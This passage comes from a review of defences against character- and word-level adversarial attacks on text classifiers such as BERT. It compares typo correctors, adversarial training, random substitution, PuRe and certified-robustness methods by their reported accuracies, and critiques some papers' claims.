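The corrector had not done well even under the old rules. Its accuracy was 75.0% with one edit and 68.0% with two in the original tests, and at most 53.2% when Jones and colleagues allowed a typo in every word. Charmer's 70.34% success rate leaves accuracy of about 26%. The figures aren't exactly comparable because each team trained its own copy. But accuracy on unaltered text stayed between 88% and 90%, so most of the decline must come from larger budgets and better searches. With no rules, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool the model with the corrector and 1.47 without it, so the corrector didn't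 make the attack harder.

One could object that the rules were meant to keep the texts readable. Rayner and colleagues found that errors at the start of a word slow readers down most, and the rule about last letters prevents "now" from becoming "not". Some attacks that succeed without these rules may therefore produce texts that are hard to read or have a different correct label. The lowercase rule is harder to defend this way, because when it alone is dropped, the other rules still protect first and last characters and short words. In the study by Formento and colleagues, the two reviewers gave the original label to 98% of texts with punctuation inside words. Nobody has checked Charmer's texts in this way, but the 98.09% seems the most damaging result.

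Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that these defences provide a false sense of robustness. That is fair for the two systems as built, but other correctors might still work, since the retest did not include a recogniser trained on a wider range of characters or a filter that removes stray symbols first. Robust encodings are harder to extend. As the defence covers more typos, more words share a typo, and keeping the codes stable then means merging more words that the classifier needs to tell apart.

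### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training generates altered texts while the model is learning and trains the model to give them the original label. It doesn't need an explicit list of typos to correct, but its protection depends on which texts the training attack produces.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this with HotFlip on their character-level news classifier:

| Training | Error on unaltered items | Attack success rate |
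|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random letter changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's letter changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's edits worked best and also made the model slightly more accurate on unaltered text, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. To save computation, the training attack calculated the gradient once and made all its flips together, while the test attack used a beam search. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness mainly to this difference.

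Pruthi and colleagues had less success with adversarial training, as their results for BERT show. Their models learned to handle the altered training texts but failed when the attacker misspelt words that had not been attacked during training.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared training at the two levels on the same model. They trained BERT on SST-2 five times with Charmer's character edits and five times with word-piece replacements from TextGrad. Both versions used a method that rewards the right answer on the original sentence and penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the original and altered sentences. The table gives averages, with Charmer as the character-level test and TextFooler as the word-level one:

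| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Character attack success | Word attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| On character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| On word replacements | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training against character-level attacks did not protect against word-level attacks, or vice versa. A model that keeps its answer when "good" becomes "goood" has apparently learned nothing that helps when "good" becomes "decent". Robustness to one attack is therefore poor evidence of general robustness, even when training has clearly worked against that attack.

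Abad Rocamora and colleagues also say that word-level training harms robustness to character-level attacks. The evidence is weak, because the rise in attack success rate from 64.0% to 67.3% is smaller than the variation of almost five points between runs. Accuracy under the character attack did fall, from about 33% after ordinary training to about 26% after word-level training, because the model also makes more mistakes on unaltered text.

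The character-level test was easier than the word-level one, which may explain why character-level attacks look much easier to train against. It allowed only one edit, while TextFooler could replace several words. An attacker with more character edits would do at least as well as 20.3%, and probably much better. The character-trained model also faced the same attack in training and testing, while the word-trained model had the harder task of withstanding TextFooler after training on TextGrad.

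Poor-quality training texts may also explain part of the loss of accuracy on unaltered sentences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a figure from TextGrad's developers that 56.5% of its attacks change the meaning. If some of those changes reverse the sentiment, training the model to keep the original label teaches it wrong answers. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from other causes.

### Defences without a list of attacks

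Wang and Wang defend against word swaps by replacing some words in each training review with randomly chosen synonyms, choosing new ones each time the model processes the review. Their system also makes random replacements in every text it classifies after training. This is meant to make an attacker's synonyms resemble the variations the model was trained on.

These are the accuracies of an LSTM on IMDB reviews, under random synonym swaps and under the WordNet-based attack PWWS:

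| Training | Unaltered | Random synonyms | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.8% | 80.6% | 26.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.9% | 77.8% | 29.3% |
| Random substitution | 87.0% | 83.1% | 82.2% |

If the last row reflects true robustness, word-level attacks are fairly easy to defend against, contrary to what Wang and Wang say. But PWWS may instead be missing texts that would fool the model. It chooses which words to replace by comparing the model's scores, and the random substitutions change those scores from one query to the next. Against the ordinary model, PWWS lowers accuracy by 54 points more than random synonyms do, but against the defended model the difference is less than one point. This could happen because the defended model is robust or because the noise has reduced the search to guessing. An attack that averaged the scores over repeated queries could help distinguish the two explanations.

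A defence from 2025, PuRe, makes no substitutions. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* describes how it changes the vectors inside the model just before the final classification. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be a table with one row for the vector of each token in the sentence. PuRe finds $\mathbf{v}_1$, the single direction that accounts for most of the contents of the table, and removes that direction from every row:

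$$\mathbf{X} \leftarrow \mathbf{X} - (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{v}_1)\mathbf{v}_1^{\top}.$$

The researchers' hypothesis is that vectors spread more evenly across directions leave an attacker fewer weak spots to exploit. The model then learns its task with this step in place and never sees an adversarial example. On SST-2, BERT had these accuracies:

| Version of BERT | Unaltered | TextFooler | PWWS | TextBugger |
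|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 6.3% | 13.8% | 30.4% |
| With PuRe | 90.9% | 30.4% | 36.0% | 47.2% |

The defence helped against two synonym attacks and against TextBugger, which mixes typos with word swaps, but lowered results on unaltered text by about one point. A single defence can therefore improve results against more than one kind of change, though BERT was still wrong on more than half of the sentences under every attack. None of the attacks compared was purely character-level.

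PuRe helped the more recent language model Qwen2.5 much less. The model's accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%, and PuRe did no better against TextBugger or PWWS. Removing the three strongest directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%. The researchers suggest that larger generative models spread the effect of an attack over more directions.

### Proving that no listed synonym works

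A proof covers every permitted text, so it avoids the uncertainty about missed attacks. The texts can't be checked one by one, so Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation to analyse them together.

One kind of proof starts by recording, for each position in the text, the smallest and largest value of each number across the vectors of the original word and all its permitted substitutes. It then uses these ranges to calculate, layer by layer, the smallest and largest values the network could produce. The prediction is safe from these substitutions if the correct label still scores highest in the worst case.

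Take the two-word review "good film" and a toy classifier that represents each word by two numbers. It adds up all four numbers and calls the review positive if the total is above 0.5. Each word has one permitted substitute:

| Original | Substitute | Range of first number | Range of second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| good (3, 1) | decent (1, 2) | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| film (0, 1) | movie (1, −1) | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |

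The lowest total the ranges allow is $1 + 1 + 0 - 1 = 1$, which is above 0.5, so all four versions of the review must be positive. This one calculation covers every combination, and the same kind of calculation can cover $10^{31}$ combinations for a long IMDB review.

The actual totals are 5 for "good film", 4 for "good movie", 4 for "decent film" and 3 for "decent movie". The bound of 1 is lower than any of them because it combines the first number of "decent" with the second number of "good", and no single word has both. If the classifier required a total above 2, it would still be right about all four reviews, but the proof would fail, so certified accuracy can be lower than robust accuracy.

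In a real network, the ranges tend to widen at each layer. Jia and colleagues counter this by training the network to keep its worst-case loss low, which also tightens the bounds. Their certified accuracy of 74.2% on IMDB came from a shallow convolutional network trained this way. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method gives no usable result for BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers.

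*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies similar bounds to synonyms in a word-level model and to letter replacements in a character-level one. It starts from a simplex, a region whose corners are the altered inputs, instead of separate ranges for each number. In the example, this would allow only mixtures of "good" and "decent", whose two numbers never add up to less than 3, so the lowest total for the review would be 3, which is exact. According to Jones and colleagues, the method guarantees 74.9% accuracy on SST-2 against three letter replacements. It doesn't cover insertions or deletions, which are harder to handle because they shift all the later letters.

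Another approach works with models of any design because the proof doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) calls it structure-free. *SAFER*, which reported a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, uses this approach. It classifies many randomly altered versions of a text and takes the majority label. Suppose 90% of the versions are classified as positive, and one can show that no permitted change to the text shifts that share by more than 30 percentage points. At least 60% will then remain positive after any permitted change, so the majority label will too. Because SAFER estimates the 90% from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

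*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports certified accuracies of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp. It presents the IMDB result as clearly better than earlier methods, although *SAFER* had already reported a figure 11 points higher on IMDB. The two papers presumably used different synonym lists or test conditions, so a certified accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the synonym list used.

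A synonym certificate covers only the words on its list, and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* shows how much this can matter. BERT defended with *SAFER* scored 91.8% on unaltered SST-2 sentences but 7.6% under TextFooler, hardly better than undefended BERT. The paper's comparison uses different texts from the IMDB proof and doesn't report certified accuracies. However, TextFooler chooses its own candidate words, which can fall outside the list a defence was built for.

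### Bounds on how fast the output can change

Bouri and colleagues limit how strongly a model's output can react to changes in its word vectors. Let $\mathcal{M}_{ij}$ be an upper limit on the rate at which output $i$ changes with input number $j$, and let $\mathcal{T}_{ijk}$ be a limit on how quickly that rate itself changes. If a word swap changes the inputs by $\delta$, then

$$|F^i(x + \delta) - F^i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

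Training keeps both sets of limits small, so the output changes slowly and smoothly. An earlier version of the method used only $\mathcal{M}$, and Bouri and colleagues say adding $\mathcal{T}$ gives tighter guarantees.

The inequality is true, but it doesn't support that claim. They define $\mathcal{M}$ as a limit that holds everywhere in the permitted region, so the first sum is already a valid bound by itself, provided the whole path from $x$ to $x + \delta$ lies in the region. Similarly, a car that never exceeds 60 miles an hour can't travel more than 60 miles in an hour, however sharply it accelerates. With a rate of at most 2, a curvature of at most 1 and a change of 0.5, the first term gives a bound of 1, and adding the second loosens it to 1.125. Limiting the curvature may still help in training, but experiments would have to show that.

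The paper's abstract reports improving "certified robust accuracy" by up to 23.4%. However, the paper's figure of 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, is the accuracy under a particle swarm attack, not a certified accuracy.

It also counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The network was right on 63.3% of unaltered texts, so under attack it was right on about $0.633 \times 0.907$, or 57%, of all texts. The method using only $\mathcal{M}$ was right on 72.8% of unaltered texts and scored 67.3% under attack. If the 67.3% also counts only texts first classified correctly, that method was right under attack on about 49% of all texts, and the new method is better by 8 points. If it counts all texts, the new method is worse by 10 points.

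The paper's definition implies the same denominator for every method, but its results give some reason to suspect that the denominators differ. All the older methods score lower under attack than on unaltered text, while the new one nearly always scores higher. For interval bounds on IMDB, the paper reports 76.0% under the genetic attack, close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues found when counting all reviews.

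The bounds are also limited in scope. Bouri and colleagues consider only the eight nearest neighbours of each word within a set distance, and they keep the number of words fixed. For their LSTM, they compute the bound only at the last step in each reading direction, although changing a word early in a text affects many steps before that.

### Proofs for any character edit

The typo proofs described so far apply only to edits in certain places or of certain kinds. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) covers every insertion, deletion and replacement up to a given edit distance. Its method, LipsLev, limits how much a single edit can change the model's scores. If the correct label leads by 1.5 and one edit can reduce the lead by at most 1, the prediction is proven safe against one edit but not against two.

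On AG News, the best version of LipsLev compares as follows with RS-Del, an older method that takes a vote over copies of the text with random deletions:

| Method | Unaltered accuracy | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipsLev | 74.80% | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 |
| RS-Del | 48.20% | 4.60% | 0.90% | 1.68 |

LipsLev is far ahead here, but in one setting on a second dataset, RS-Del certified 22.0% of texts at one edit and LipsLev 14.7%. Even on AG News, accuracy on unaltered text is well below the 92% of the ordinary network that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked.

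The certified figures are only lower bounds, so these models may withstand typos far more often than has been proved. Certifying every edit is also the wrong goal for some tasks. A perfect sentiment classifier could not be certified on "The recut film is now good", because changing one letter turns "now" into "not" and reverses the correct label. Single edits seldom change the topic of a news item, so this problem probably explains little of the result on AG News.

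### Comparing certified accuracies

Set side by side, the certified figures don't show which level is easier to defend:

| Changes covered | Texts | Guaranteed accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of listed word swaps | IMDB | 74.2% | Jia and colleagues |
| Any number of listed word swaps | IMDB | 76.45% | *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* |
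| Three letter replacements | SST-2 | 74.9% | *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* |
| One inner typo in every word | SST-2 | 80.7% | Jones and colleagues |
| Any one character edit | AG News | 38.8% | *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* |
| Any two character edits | AG News | 13.9% | *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* |

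The character-level results range from 13.9% to 80.7%, and the word-level results fall inside that range. These results come from different models and datasets, and they also cover different kinds of changes. The number of permitted texts is a poor guide to how hard a guarantee is to obtain. Allowing one typo in every word produces an average of $10^{97}$ versions of each sentence, while allowing any two edits to a 100-character text produces at most about 150 million, yet guaranteed accuracy is much lower with the two edits.

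The larger set is easier to cover because its typos follow a pattern that the encodings can undo. Two unrestricted edits can fall anywhere, including places where an edit hides a word or turns it into another. A synonym list also gives the defender a pattern, because it fixes in advance which words may replace which. An attacker need not follow either pattern, and none of the guarantees in the table covers a text with a typo in one word and a synonym in the next.
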